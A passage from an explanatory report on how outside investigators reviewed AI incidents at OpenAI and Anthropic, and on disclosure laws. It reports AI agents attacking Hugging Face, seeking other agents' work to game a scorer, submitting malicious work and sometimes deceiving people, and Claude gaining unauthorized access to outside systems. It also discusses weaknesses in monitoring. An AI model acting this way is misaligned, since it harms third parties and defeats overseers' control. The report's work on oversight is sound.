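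These doubts affect the findings about the agents' motives more than the number of messages. The number comes mostly from simple text searches, which anyone with the data could repeat, while the motives depend much more on the model's judgment. To support the claim that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, METR reports a sweep of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' work. It judged that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications carefully. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, and it isn't fully clear from the published evidence which motive mattered more.

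The finding that the agents only rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable to bias, because a model that favored the agents would miss evidence of deception. The malicious submission was among the strongest examples the sweeps found, and the model had described even that one too favorably. METR therefore says it can't rule out worse cases.

### Grading the investigation

On Ghanem's scale, the investigation would get these grades:

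| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the reviewer | 2 | The investigators came from separate organizations and took no fee, but OpenAI invited them and they had no enforceable right of access |
| Shared components | 0 | The same version of the same model did the analysis and took part in the attack |
| Integrity of evidence | 1 | The records came from logs that OpenAI controlled |

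Its independence grade is therefore 0, the same as for an agent that reviews its own work. That is too harsh as an overall verdict, because the scale doesn't take into account that the investigators wrote their own prompts, tested coverage, read many passages themselves and published a long account of what might be wrong.

The grade is still useful for deciding what to improve. With a different developer's model and separate software, the investigation would have scored a 1, and its weakest point would have become the company's control of the logs. OpenAI might have refused to show its research secrets to a competitor's model, but running an open-weight model on a computer at OpenAI's offices would have kept them inside the company. Even a weaker model could have reread a few hundred of the passages on which the most sensitive conclusions were based.

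### Criticism of the terms

Some readers objected online to calling this investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only seven questions, supplied the model and kept the right to redact. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Others thought METR should have withdrawn when it could not study how the agents had begun to cooperate. Several critics nonetheless praised the investigators and blamed the company for the restrictions.

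*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The company's accompanying blog post does quote more than a dozen short passages. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside investigators' report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers who wanted to judge the agents' motives therefore relied heavily on the investigators' report, from which OpenAI had removed most of the verbatim quotations.

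METR answers part of the criticism in its own report. It lists the excluded subjects and thanks OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts, raising the speed limits and inviting the team back twice. It also admits that the investigators knew their report might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR says it stands by its substantive conclusions and considers the investigation an excellent precedent.

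OpenAI published its account on the same day, so it was not replying to the later criticism. In the account, OpenAI calls the work by METR and Redwood independent and does not discuss its power to redact that work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the assessment informed the company's analysis and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

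The critics are right about the incentive, and METR's admission supports them. An investigator who needs the company's goodwill has a reason to soften her wording even if nobody asks her to, as did an auditor in Gujarat who hoped for another contract. But without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's version. The drafts also gave the investigators some leverage. They stated that the investigators' records were incomplete, so OpenAI had to choose between publishing that weakness and supplying more data, and it supplied more data.

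### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR worked under different terms when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argued there that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by reading the company's internal version of the report. They had no transcripts of their own to analyze. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

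Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring, since it might not hold once Anthropic trains a more capable model.

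The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring can help someone exploit it. But withholding them made the public version more favorable than the full one, and readers learned this only because outsiders had read both.

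The *Risk Report* also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review may catch errors in the argument, but as outside evidence it would get the lowest grade for both control and shared components.

Preparing records for an outside reader can also reveal gaps in a company's own search, as it did at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. An AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

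Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Coverage was much better, but the reviewer was again the company's own model, and nobody outside the company appears to have measured how many incidents the scan and review together would miss.

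In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and gave up any veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six staff also received company computers and desks.

METR's greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could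 and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published the same day and was based on the same access. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could do | What readers can check |
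|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | Redact non-public information | Many examples and a detailed method, but not the transcripts |
| Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact the review, though it did neither | The reasoning, against the public version of the risk report |
| Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so | The conclusions, with most of the key evidence missing |

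A review from which the company redacted nothing can therefore be the least thorough of the three. Readers need to know what the reviewers saw before they take the lack of redactions as reassurance.

### What the law makes companies submit

All of these arrangements were voluntary. New laws require the largest AI developers to disclose more, but mostly in documents that the companies write themselves.

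California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and why the event qualifies.

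New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

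The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that develop the most capable models and sign the code's safety chapter send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents. They also agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

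| Rule | Main documents | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model reports, risk summaries and incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and incident reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and incident reports | State officials |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Documents for a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor |
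| EU code of practice | Framework, model reports and incident reports | The AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators |

The EU code comes closest to giving a regulator source records. It requires a model report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are useful for understanding a test but too few to show that a problem is rare. If all five were clean, up to 45% of the remaining runs could still contain the problem, at 95% confidence. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are stronger than those METR had at OpenAI.

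None of these rules appears to deal specifically with AI analysis. They don't specify whether a company may use its own model to search its records for incidents, whether it must disclose that it did, or how it should test the result. General duties still apply. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even when a company has a model write them. But a regulator would have trouble proving a violation if the model had never reported the relevant transcript.

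The gap could affect whether a company must report an incident. Most kinds of critical incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face qualifies might therefore depend on whether the agents tried to deceive people. A company that relied on a model biased in the agents' favor to judge this could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

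Employees may know more than the company's model and reports reveal, but SB 53 mainly protects those who report to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It may not cover someone who speaks to an outside evaluator. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says he was punished for doing that.

### What a regulator would need to repeat the analysis

Even METR's own team could not easily redo its work. The transcripts stayed with OpenAI, and the investigators wrote parts of the report after leaving. They admit in their notes that they lost track of which agent had written one passage, could not confirm how one experiment ended, and no longer remembered some of their early sweeps. A regulator would need to keep a secure copy of the working files, including every prompt, model response and draft. The drafts would also show what the company's comments had changed.

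An investigator would need the legal power to choose which dates to examine and to obtain the records. For the Hugging Face attack, those dates would run from May to at least July 19. The company should preserve everything as soon as it discovers an incident and give an outside witness a digest of the files. It should also supply the original time of each action. METR's transcripts lacked these times, so the team estimated them. In tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

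To check coverage without relying on OpenAI's copy of the message board, she could draw a random sample of the attackers' requests from Hugging Face's server logs and look for the agent that sent each one. The agents' use of other services would need similar checks.

Repeating the analysis exactly would require the same version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same settings. OpenAI had turned off some of the model's safety filters for the investigators because they had interfered with reading about hacking. If the company retires the model or restores the filters, another team could get different answers from the same transcripts. The regulator could order the company to keep the unreleased research model and let her experts run it in isolation, to find out whether it behaves the same way when a task is possible or when no other agents are present.

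Repeating the sweeps with the same model would reproduce its biases along with its findings, so the investigator should also run them with a strong model from another developer. People should then read the transcripts to settle any disagreements between the models. Planting cases of deception would show how many each model misses.

METR's costs give a rough idea of the budget for such an investigation. One team used about $400,000 of computing in six days, and a second model could add a similar amount. Time to read the results may be harder to find, since three people could not finish reading those from their own sweeps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.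 A regulator who adopted that proposal would need staff who can read transcripts well enough to notice when a summary is too favorable.
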